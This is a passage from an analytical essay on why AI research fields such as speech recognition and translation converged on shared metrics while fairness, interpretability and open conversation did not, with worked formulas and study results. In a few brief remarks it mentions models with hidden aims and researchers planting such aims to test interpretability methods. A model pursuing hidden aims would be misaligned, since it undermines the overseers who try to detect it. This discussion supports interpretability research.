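A developer might settle for satisfying the definitions approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this is possible only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, base rates of 40% and 42% give false positive rates of 20% and 22%, a gap few people would object to. With the same PPV and FNR, the Broward County base rates give 19% and 31%. A developer can also accept a gap in PPV to narrow the gap in false positive rates. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, letting the second group's PPV fall to 0.6 raises its false positive rate from 0.13 to 0.20, which is closer to the first group's 0.30. Somebody still has to decide whether that is worth making flags less reliable for the second group.

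Another response is to choose a definition for each use. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and college admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. This approach is sensible for someone building a particular system, but it gives the field a list of metrics instead of one, and people can still disagree about which definition suits a single use, as they did over COMPAS.

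A more ambitious approach is to ask why the groups differ. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a program that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Because of unequal access to care, past costs were much lower for Black patients than for white patients with comparable needs. Comparing how accurately the program predicted costs would not have revealed that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

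Counterfactual fairness formalizes this approach. It requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group and their life had differed accordingly. To compute it, researchers need a model of what causes what, and they can rarely tell from data alone which model is right. They must also decide which causes are unfair. If bad schools lowered an applicant's test score, people will disagree about whether an employer may use the score. The causal approach can explain a disparity better than an error rate can, but it adds another choice that researchers may disagree about.

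### Why the law can pick a threshold

In 1978 federal agencies in the United States adopted the four-fifths rule for hiring and promotion. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the highest rate for any group, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.70, which is below the threshold.

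The 80% threshold is arbitrary, and the size of the gap depends on whether one compares hiring rates or rejection rates. If an employer hires 10% of one group and 7% of another, the ratio of hiring rates is again 0.70, but the rejection rates of 90% and 93% are almost equal. The rule is workable without being exactly right because officials use it to decide when to look more closely, and an employer below the threshold can still defend its test as necessary for the job. The agencies can also treat smaller gaps as evidence, or discount larger ones that come from only a few applicants.

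Officials also have to decide cases, and have the authority to do so even when people disagree about what is fair. Researchers have no such authority over one another, so a researcher who thinks demographic parity is the wrong standard can publish a paper that uses equalized odds, and reviewers have no good reason to reject it.

Enforcement of a legal standard like this can weaken for political reasons. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement against practices that discriminate only in their effects. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, uses the same kind of ratio as the federal rule but sets no passing score.

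### What researchers compute

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) reviews 95 studies and finds no dominant metric. Average odds difference and related metrics appear in 26, demographic parity in 25, and equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, in 24. Disparate impact, the ratio behind the four-fifths rule, appears in 13, and counterfactual fairness in two. Many researchers avoid choosing a single metric, and the review lists 21 studies that used both of the two most common ones.

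Fairness researchers agree more on data than on metrics. The Adult Census Income dataset appears in 48 of the studies, and ProPublica's COMPAS data in 30. But shared data is only part of what a common yardstick requires. Satellite researchers also have only part of it, because they share standard quantities but not benchmarks.

The most common metric also shows what can go wrong when researchers average two kinds of unfairness. Average odds difference is

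½ [(FPR_a − FPR_b) + (TPR_a − TPR_b)]

where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. For COMPAS the two gaps are about 21 and 20 points, so the result is about 0.21. But if one group's false positive rate were 20 points higher and its true positive rate 20 points lower, the result would be zero, even though the program treated that group worse on both counts.

Software developers have even more metrics to choose from. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, note that the popular toolkit AI Fairness 360 offers about 70. They examined 60 public software projects that used fairness toolkits on practical problems. Developers used general measures, such as counts of false positives, in 83% of the projects, and directly applied a metric that compares groups in only 17%. The second figure may understate how often developers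 compared groups, because the general measures can be turned into group comparisons. Das and colleagues also found that developers struggled to understand what fairness meant in their own projects.

### Testing language models for bias

Researchers have written special tests for chatbots because a chatbot makes no single decision whose error rates they could compare. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses three well-known ones. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet contrast stereotyped statements with alternatives. BBQ contains questions such as which of two people, one old and one young, forgot a password. If the text doesn't reveal who did, the right answer is "unknown".

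BBQ's usual bias score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

For questions with too little information, researchers multiply s by the model's error rate. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 such questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 8 and the opposite answer to 2. Then s is 0.6, but the final score is 0.06. The first number describes the model's guesses, and the second also reflects how rarely it guesses. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some studies replace the original scores with their own, so readers can't always tell whether two models differ or only the formulas do.

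The way a question is posed can affect a fairness score even more than the formula used to calculate it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) asked models about people one at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") and in pairs ("Mary or James?"), and measured preference from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. On one set of scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.77 in favor of women when it had to choose, but almost exactly 0 when it judged each person separately. The difference largely disappeared when the text contained enough information to determine the answer. Both results may be valid, since some employers assess applicants one by one and others compare them. *HALF* (2025) objects that most bias benchmarks aren't grounded in how people use the models.

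Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten leading models. Eight tests detected gender bias related to occupations. On the other two, including BBQ, most models gave neutral answers nearly every time, so there was little bias to measure. The researchers compared how the eight tests ranked the models using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and near 0 if they have nothing in common. It was 0.07, no better than chance. The tests also disagreed about the direction of the bias. Models mostly favored women when they had to choose whom to hire, but followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely.

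Some of this disagreement is noise. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, too few to reliably rank models this similar. Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, which differed more from one another. Several tests then gave more consistent results individually, but their rankings still didn't agree with one another. They conclude that the tests probably measure different things. That is plausible, though this comparison left out the two most reliable tests and included so few models that it could have missed weak agreement.

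AI companies also choose their own tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents an automated test of whether a model gives opposing political views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) connected its publication to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Equal treatment of political views is another definition of fairness, and a contestable one, because someone may think a better-supported view deserves a more favorable answer. One of Anthropic's safety reports covers political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. The bias section of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 has a single test, first-person fairness, which measures whether a chatbot's answers depend on who the user seems to be. Because the tests differ, a customer who reads both reports cannot tell which company's model is less biased.

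## Why does interpretability have no agreed score?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs. They disagree about what matters, and they have no correct answers to score against because nobody knows the true explanation of a large network's behavior. Fairness researchers also disagree about which error rates matter, but they can calculate those rates exactly.

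Someone with access to a model can look up every number in it and repeat every calculation. But a list of billions of multiplications is no use to a person, and there is no official shorter version to check a proposed explanation against.

### Different people, different explanations

A doctor may want to know whether to rely on a model's diagnosis, and a rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. An engineer wants to know why a model fails on certain inputs. A scientist may hope to learn something about disease or about neural networks. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model that behaves well has hidden aims.

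An explanation that is excellent for one person could be useless to another. A loan applicant needs a few facts about one decision, while someone looking for a hidden aim in a model needs to understand the mechanism, including parts that rarely affect the output, and may be willing to spend months studying it.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers wanted interpretability for varied and sometimes conflicting reasons, and often didn't define it. The reasons all concerned something people cared about that a model's test score left out. For example, one model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost that treatment. Test accuracy could not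 reveal the danger because the test data had the same pattern. People turn to interpretability for things they haven't managed to score, which helps explain why it is hard to score.

Lipton also distinguished transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from explanations produced after the fact, such as a list of similar past cases. Transparency can itself mean that a person can follow the entire calculation, knows what each part represents, or knows that training always reaches the same solution. Training a linear formula with thousands of inputs may reliably reach the same solution, but a person would struggle to follow the entire calculation.

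*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use. At the most realistic level, the intended users do their actual work, as when doctors make diagnoses with and without explanations. At the middle level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations. Evaluations at the third level are the cheapest and involve no people. They use a formal proxy, such as how few inputs a model uses, which is justified only if somebody has already shown that it reflects what people need.

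Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested finding good proxies by building a large table of how well each method works on each real task. This would have been a form of meta-evaluation, like the yearly contest for translation metrics. But translation researchers can reuse one set of human ratings to test dozens of metrics, while every cell in this table would require an experiment in a real application. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that language researchers rarely ran such experiments because they take so long.

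### Tests without an answer key

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Many explanation methods assign an importance to each input, such as each word in a review, and the obvious test is to delete the most important inputs. If "terrible" caused a negative rating, deleting it should change the rating. But deletion can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a gray hole in it, and the hole itself may change the model's output.

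A test called Remove and Retrain avoids this by also deleting the supposedly important inputs from the training data and training a new model. But the new model may work differently from the original. Suppose the data contains both age and year of birth, and the original model uses only age. Without age, the new model can use year of birth and lose no accuracy, so the test would wrongly suggest that age had not mattered to the original. People who use explanations also often lack the access needed to retrain the model, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out.

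In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. An explanation of what the network has learned should then change, but some popular methods for images produced nearly the same picture as before, apparently because they mostly traced the edges in the photograph. This check is good at catching methods that ignore the model, but passing it proves little, because a method that scrambled the weights into meaningless importance scores would pass too.

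A third approach is to show people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. But people can often predict an accurate model's output without understanding the model. If a model labels 95% of photographs correctly, someone who ignores the explanation and names what they see will predict about 95% of its answers. Researchers can correct for this by including a group that sees no explanation and by choosing cases the model gets wrong. The test is still nearly useless for rare behavior. If a hidden aim affected one conversation in ten thousand, an explanation that left it out could still produce 99.99% correct predictions.

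### When explanations disagree

Krishna's group interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The simplest of the researchers' six measures of agreement is

feature agreement = |A ∩ B| / k

where A and B are the sets of k inputs that two methods consider most important. If one method's top three are age, prior crimes and time in jail, and the other's are age, sex and prior crimes, feature agreement is 2/3. A stricter version, rank agreement, counts only inputs in the same position on both lists. Here only age qualifies, so it is 1/3.

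"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six popular methods for explaining a model's predictions on four datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS data. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which score large patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had one of 0.001.

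Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods answer different questions. Suppose a program calculates

risk = 3 × (prior crimes) + 0.1 × (age)

for a 30-year-old with no prior crimes. The gradient method asks how much the risk would change if an input rose by one. It gives 3 for prior crimes and 0.1 for age, so prior crimes matter most. Another method multiplies the gradient by the input's value, which gives 0 for prior crimes and 3 for age, so age matters most. Both are correct, and the formula is completely known. On the COMPAS data, these two methods did consistently disagree, while each agreed with a close relative. An answer key would therefore not settle every dispute, because people would still have to agree on what "important" means.

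In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky because explanations are most valuable when a model has learned something unexpected, as in the asthma case. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

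*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could spare users the difficulty of choosing between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and all be wrong.

### Splitting a network into features

More recent research studies the inside of language models. At each layer, a model represents its input text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because one may respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers.

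A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates the activations x as

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is how strongly the feature is active. In its basic form, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most of the z's to zero, so that a few features account for each piece of text and a person can try to interpret them. A larger λ produces fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers mostly judged new designs by this trade-off and considered a design better if it had a lower error with the same number of active features.

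Like perplexity, this score is automatic, needs no labels and comes from the training objective. But a model gets its best expected perplexity by giving the true probabilities, whereas an autoencoder can improve its score by learning worse features. Suppose "mammal" and "pig" are separate features, so a text about a pig activates both. An autoencoder can reconstruct the same text with one active feature if it learns "pig, including everything mammals have in common" and "mammal, except pigs". The score improves, but a researcher who labels the second feature "mammal" will wrongly expect it to activate on pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption and have found it in real autoencoders.

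*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all common ones, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a hidden aim that is rarely active.

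### SAEBench and its audit

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, responded to the weaknesses of the usual score by testing more than 200 autoencoders with eight metrics. One metric, called loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the reconstruction:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's normal cross-entropy loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is high, at 0.95, even though the loss with the reconstruction is 20% higher than normal. By the power law in the section on perplexity, this is roughly the loss of a model trained with 38 times less computation.

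Other metrics test whether features are useful. In RAVEL, researchers alter features to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, and check whether it still gives French as the language spoken there. A design called Matryoshka did slightly worse than the best designs on reconstruction but scored highest on five of the eight metrics. The best number of active features also depended on the metric. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the metrics cannot be meaningfully combined into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and different users need different things.

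SAEBench became the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One of its creators, Chanin, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in one setting, three times each. Only seven of the 34 metrics (counting variants) reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs.

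Two metrics failed more basic checks. Scores on one got worse as training went on. The other, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that doctors are men, and measures whether removing a few features corrects it. Chanin ran an artificial version of this test with known features and included a perfect autoencoder built from those features. The perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

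The metrics ranked very different autoencoders in moderately similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For similar autoencoders the correlation was only 0.08, although most new papers report small improvements. The most reliable usefulness test was a new version of an existing one, which checks whether a few features are enough to identify a concept such as a person's profession. The new version uses 113 datasets instead of five, so better data may solve part of the problem.

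A reliable metric could still measure the wrong thing. Korznikov's group also trained autoencoders on real language models, with part of each autoencoder fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on identifying concepts (0.69 versus 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72). These scores are therefore poor evidence that fully trained autoencoders find something real. The result doesn't show that they find nothing real, because the rest of each partly random autoencoder still learned, and one version let its directions turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points.

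### A benchmark for mechanisms

SAEBench tests only sparse autoencoders. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for comparing different kinds of methods, with public leaderboards and a private test set, much as in the common task method. In one of its two tracks, methods look for a circuit, a small set of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with the values it would have had on a different sentence, and measures how strongly the model still prefers "Mary". The circuit's faithfulness is

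f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the strength of that preference. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model.

Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some looked for components that help with the task, and others for every component that affects it, including harmful ones. If a circuit leaves out a harmful component, its faithfulness score f might be 1.2, which is better than 1 for the first goal but an error of 0.2 for the second. Mueller and colleagues therefore defined two metrics, one for each goal, both averaged over circuits of many sizes. On the second metric, where 0 is best, random circuits in the small model GPT-2 scored 0.75 on the "Mary" task and the best method scored 0.02, a difference that is hard to attribute to noise.

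The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. For example, researchers might suspect that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If they replace the supposed "carry" with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No method did well on this task. The methods may have failed, or the models may not carry ones at all, and nobody can tell which without already knowing how the models add.

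Sparse autoencoders added little where methods did find concepts. One concept was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question. In Google's Gemma 2, interventions on this concept had the expected effect 76% of the time with a method trained to find it, 63% with selected ordinary neurons, and 54% with selected autoencoder features.

Other groups then competed on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, and that more flexible, nonlinear methods were much better at finding concepts. The second result should be interpreted carefully, because a flexible enough method may compute a concept itself instead of finding it in the model.

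The benchmark has not unified the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, finds that the field still lacks widely accepted standards. Papers on autoencoders report reconstruction and sparsity, while papers on circuits report faithfulness or speed. The survey also leaves open whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objective ground truth. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests holding methods to the scientific standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability instead. None of the four families of methods it considers meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and Chanin cites a finding that two trained on the same data with different random starts share only about 30% of their features.

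### Networks with a known answer

One remedy is to build a network, or artificial activations, with a known structure, so that researchers can score an explanation against it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a large standard set of such data in *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin used in the audit. They describe it as a lower-bound test. Its activations are sums of feature directions, which may be only roughly true in a real model, so a design that can't find the features in this data is unlikely to find them in a real model.

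Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because the result can depend on how researchers built the data. The design that recovered 43% of Korznikov's features recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common. In Chanin's tests, the correlation between Spurious Correlation Removal and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the artificial data.

Mueller and colleagues included a network trained to contain a known circuit for the "Mary" task. The method that measures the effect of each connection exactly scored best on GPT-2, but on the known circuit it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 from random guessing. They suggest that it may have done poorly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Researchers can check a method's answer against the known circuit, but the artificial network may not resemble real models like GPT-2, whose correct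 circuit is unknown.

### Useful compared with what?

The other remedy is to test whether an explanation helps with a practical task more than simple alternatives do, rather than whether it is true. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two sizes of Gemma 2. In the detection task, a method must recognize whether a text contains the concept. The score is the probability that it rates a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. In the steering task, the method must make the model include the concept in its answers. An AI judge rates the concept's presence, the answer's relevance and the answer's fluency from 0 to 2, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

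| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of further training) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
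| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods on both tasks, even though the concepts came from a list of autoencoder features. The labels were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used examples to choose the feature, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labeled features with more supervision and came close to LoRA at steering, which suggests that the first results underestimated autoencoders. But LoRA did much worse than a simple written instruction in the original test.

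This kind of test has a clear outcome, and redefining what an explanation is can't improve a method's result. Counting words, which requires no access to the model's internals, does about as well as the 0.917 reported for detection, a score that would have looked impressive without the baselines. Chanin cites similar results from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after the autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks.

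But practical tests don't produce one score for the field. The ranking of methods depends on the task, and the linear classifier is almost the best for detection but one of the worst for steering. A method can also succeed without helping anyone understand the model, as a written instruction does when it steers the model better than any other method.

The simple methods in AxBench also need someone to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, and AxBench doesn't test that. This is the most important ability for finding a model's hidden aims, and testing it requires a model whose hidden aim somebody already knows, usually because researchers planted it.

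## What predicts whether a field will converge?

Researchers in speech recognition, language modeling, image classification and machine translation each came to share a metric. Researchers in open conversation, fairness and interpretability did not. Seven conditions might explain the difference:

1. Ground truth is cheap, so somebody can supply good enough answers for a large test.
2. A program computes the score fast enough for daily use.
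3. An outside body pays for research and controls the test data.
4. Researchers have little conflict over the goal.
5. The score tracks what users want.
6. The score is hard to game, meaning that it rarely improves unless the system does.
7. The field has an accepted way to test the metric and replace it.

The table rates each field at the time it adopted its metric, or over its whole history if it never adopted one. The four fields that converged are on the left.

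| | Speech | Language modeling | Image classification | Translation | Open conversation | Fairness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap ground truth | Yes: typed transcripts | Yes: the text itself | Yes: one crowd label per picture | Partly: one good translation of many | No: good replies can differ completely | Partly: arrests, not crimes | No: nobody knows the true explanation |
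| Fast automatic score | Yes: shared scoring program | Yes: same formula as in training | Yes: compares labels | Yes: counts word sequences | Yes: BLEU, borrowed | Yes: error rates | Yes: reconstruction error, for example |
| Outside body with money and test data | Yes: DARPA and the standards bureau | No: anyone could use the texts | Partly: hidden answers, no grants | Yes: DARPA and NIST | Partly: money, but no reusable test | No: agencies regulate but run no shared test | No: researchers run their own tests |
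| Little conflict over the goal | Yes: the words spoken | Yes: predict the text | Yes: name the object | Yes: keep the meaning, read well | Partly: people value different qualities | No: errors hurt different people | No: audiences need different things |
| Tracks what users want | Partly: all words count equally | Partly: good for similar models | Partly: rankings hold on other web photos | Partly: good for similar systems | No: weak or no link to ratings | No: depends on whose errors count | No: partly random autoencoders score well |
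| Hard to game | Yes: new recordings each round | Yes, for anyone who wants a low score | Partly: many papers used public labels | No: developers tuned systems on it | No: companies could publish their best variant | No: opposite gaps can cancel | No: worse features can score better |
| Way to test and replace the metric | Partly: the bureau revised its rules | Partly: checks against word errors | Partly: organizers compared measures | Yes: checks against human ratings | Partly: occasional studies | No: no experiment settles a moral dispute | Partly: networks with known structure |

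Only two rows of the table distinguish all four converged fields from the other three. Researchers in the converged fields largely agreed on the goal, and their scores tracked what users wanted at least roughly. In the other three, researchers agreed less about the goal, and the available scores were a poor guide to what people wanted.

### Money, poor references and no sponsor

Funding was not enough to get dialogue researchers to agree on one metric. DARPA and Amazon both funded evaluations, but neither left later researchers a test they could run on a new system, though DARPA had done so in speech recognition.

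Errors in the ground truth do less damage when they affect all the systems being compared about equally. Translation researchers converged on BLEU despite imperfect ground truth, and its penalty for paraphrase was similar for most of the systems they compared. For open conversation, by contrast, BLEU scores were a poor guide to quality.

Image generation researchers had no government sponsor and no right answers to score their pictures against. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, an influential kind of image generator, explicitly didn't claim to produce better pictures than existing methods. *Position* also quotes a reviewer who thought the 2014 paper might not be strong enough for the conference. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) came three years later and spread without any agency's support, much as perplexity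 had.

Customers can also bring about agreement. Church and Omar Alonso describe how computer makers came to share SPEC, a benchmark of processor speed. Engineers at rival companies disliked an earlier benchmark, Dhrystone, because their marketing departments kept asking for hardware tricks that would raise the score. When the engineers talked in a Silicon Valley bar, they found they were already testing with some of the same programs but different inputs. The companies' customers wanted to know which computer to buy, and they found even the two numbers that SPEC originally proposed too complicated.

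SPEC measures how many times as fast a computer runs each program in a set as a reference machine from 1978, then takes the geometric mean. A computer that runs one program 2 times as fast and another 8 times as fast scores √(2 × 8), or 4. The reference machine cancels out when a buyer divides one computer's score by another's, so the companies had little reason to argue over which reference machine to use.

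Customers haven't had the same effect on language models. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), the benchmarks that developers highlight serve more as flexible marketing stories than as standard measurements.

### Koch and Peterson's account

Koch and Peterson put more weight on outside pressure. They distinguish two ways for a science to decide what counts as progress. In "organic" evaluation, nobody is in charge. Reviewers accept a paper, and over the following years other researchers build on it or ignore it, weighing varied qualities such as novelty, cost and how much it explains. In "formal" evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few qualities and standardizes how they are measured, which gives a quick answer. Most sciences use both, but they use formal evaluation mainly for applied work such as clinical trials.

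According to one history, organic evaluation failed in early AI research. The field's founders could not agree on what intelligence was, and slow computers confined them to toy problems that could not settle the disagreement. DARPA put little pressure on them. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing programs, believed in funding "people, not projects", and DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 with few conditions. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum recalled that researchers helped DARPA plan its next projects, and that DARPA staff wrote the military justifications for the researchers' grants.

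After the market for AI collapsed in the 1980s, DARPA began choosing research problems itself. It broke them into tasks that a program could score and invited companies to compete with universities. Researchers could now make progress without agreeing on what intelligence was. Conferences later held similar contests without DARPA, and companies such as Netflix paid for their own.

For about 25 years, benchmarks did not narrow research to a single approach. Several kinds of learning program had similar accuracy, and many papers also plotted how many training examples a method needed. Theorists studied accuracy together with simplicity or computing time.

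Koch and Peterson argue that this balance broke down after AlexNet's victory in 2012, when benchmarking and deep learning began to reinforce each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and larger neural networks trained on more data reliably improved it. The safest way to get published was to start from the best existing network and improve it slightly. These networks were so hard to explain or analyze that reviewers and theorists had little to judge them by except their scores, which made benchmarks even more important.

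Money had the same effect. Only large companies could afford the biggest networks, and they preferred a dependable method to a risky one. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from more data and computation might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed". *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their study, calls the relationship between benchmarking and deep learning a symbiosis.

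Lotfi and colleagues base this history on archives, 45 interviews and a count of 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018. In the count, deep learning took off in 2013 while work on rival methods stagnated. We can't tell from this whether the rivals faded because benchmarks ignored their strengths or because they worked less well. Benchmarks also didn't always favor neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues point out that around 2000 another method, support vector machines, looked stronger on the tests of the day, and researchers turned away from networks.

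The account explains well why benchmarks became central to AI and why AI methods became so alike, but it explains less well why some fields share a metric and others don't. Researchers in fairness, interpretability and open conversation worked in the same period and often studied the same kinds of network, yet they did not converge on one metric.

DARPA's funding of speech recognition suggests that a funder can create some of the agreement on goals. Some researchers at Bell Labs still argued in 1989 that understanding mattered more than transcription, but DARPA didn't need to persuade them because it could pay people to work on transcription.

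### Habit and the cost of switching

*State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) compares DARPA's tests with a case studied by the historian Theodore Porter. The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis because of political pressure, not because engineers naturally preferred numbers. On this view, experts accept a numerical standard when outsiders distrust them, as funders distrusted speech researchers after Pierce's letter.

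Researchers went on to test their systems far more often than DARPA required, which distrust doesn't explain. Campolo argues that they did so because quick, unambiguous feedback became a reward in itself. Campolo quotes Liberman, who compared the work to gambling and called repeated cycles of training and testing "addictive".

Researchers need a fast automatic score to get into the habit of using one metric, but such a score doesn't necessarily unite a field. Researchers who built sparse autoencoders routinely judged them by reconstruction error and sparsity, which a program can compute after every training run. These measures did not become standard in the rest of interpretability, where people wanted other things from an explanation.

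Switching costs can also keep a metric in place. Suppose each paper reports one metric, and the value of reporting it is

q + 4s

where q is the metric's quality and s is the share of other papers that report it. The old metric has q = 1 and a better one has q = 2. If everybody uses the old metric, it is worth 5 to each author, and an author who switches alone gets only 2. If everybody switched, each would get 6. Switching pays only once more than 3/8 of the other papers have done it, so the field can stay with the worse metric indefinitely.

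Translation researchers who left BLEU faced a similar disadvantage. But they could have reported a second metric alongside BLEU, and most did not, so habit probably mattered too. Dhrystone's history suggests that a metric may stay in use even after people game it. Church and Alonso cite a textbook that describes such simple benchmarks as discredited but calls Dhrystone the most widely quoted one for embedded processors, the small computers inside other devices.

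Lotfi and colleagues describe a similar disadvantage for new methods. Researchers had proposed neural translation by 1997, but it had to compete with statistical systems that had years of tuning and shared tools behind them. Neural systems began to outperform these only in the 2010s. Benchmarks may have delayed neural systems, though the computers and data of 1997 would have held them back anyway. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks eventually vindicated the neural approach.

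Habit and the effort of switching cannot explain how a field first comes to agree on a metric. In the example above, if nobody yet uses either metric, every author should prefer the better one. BLEU gained its early advantage because the main alternatives in 2002 were worse for daily use.

### Protein structure prediction

Three other fields provide a modest test of the conditions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has held a prediction contest every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have determined a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organizers its sequence before publishing the shape. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result. The 2026 rules bar assessors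 from competing in the part they judge (CASP, 2026).

CASP's best-known metric is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the prediction over the experimental structure and, as UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* explains, finds the percentage of alpha carbons (one atom in each amino acid) that lie within a threshold distance of their correct positions. The score averages four thresholds:

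GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström, a ten-billionth of a meter, and so on.

Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids. Prediction A gets 90 exactly right but misplaces a loop of 10 by 20 ångströms. Prediction B misplaces all 100 by about 6.3 ångströms. Both have a root-mean-square error of about 6.3 ångströms (for A, √(10 × 20² / 100) ≈ 6.3). But A scores 90 on GDT_TS and B scores 25, which better reflects how useful the predictions are.

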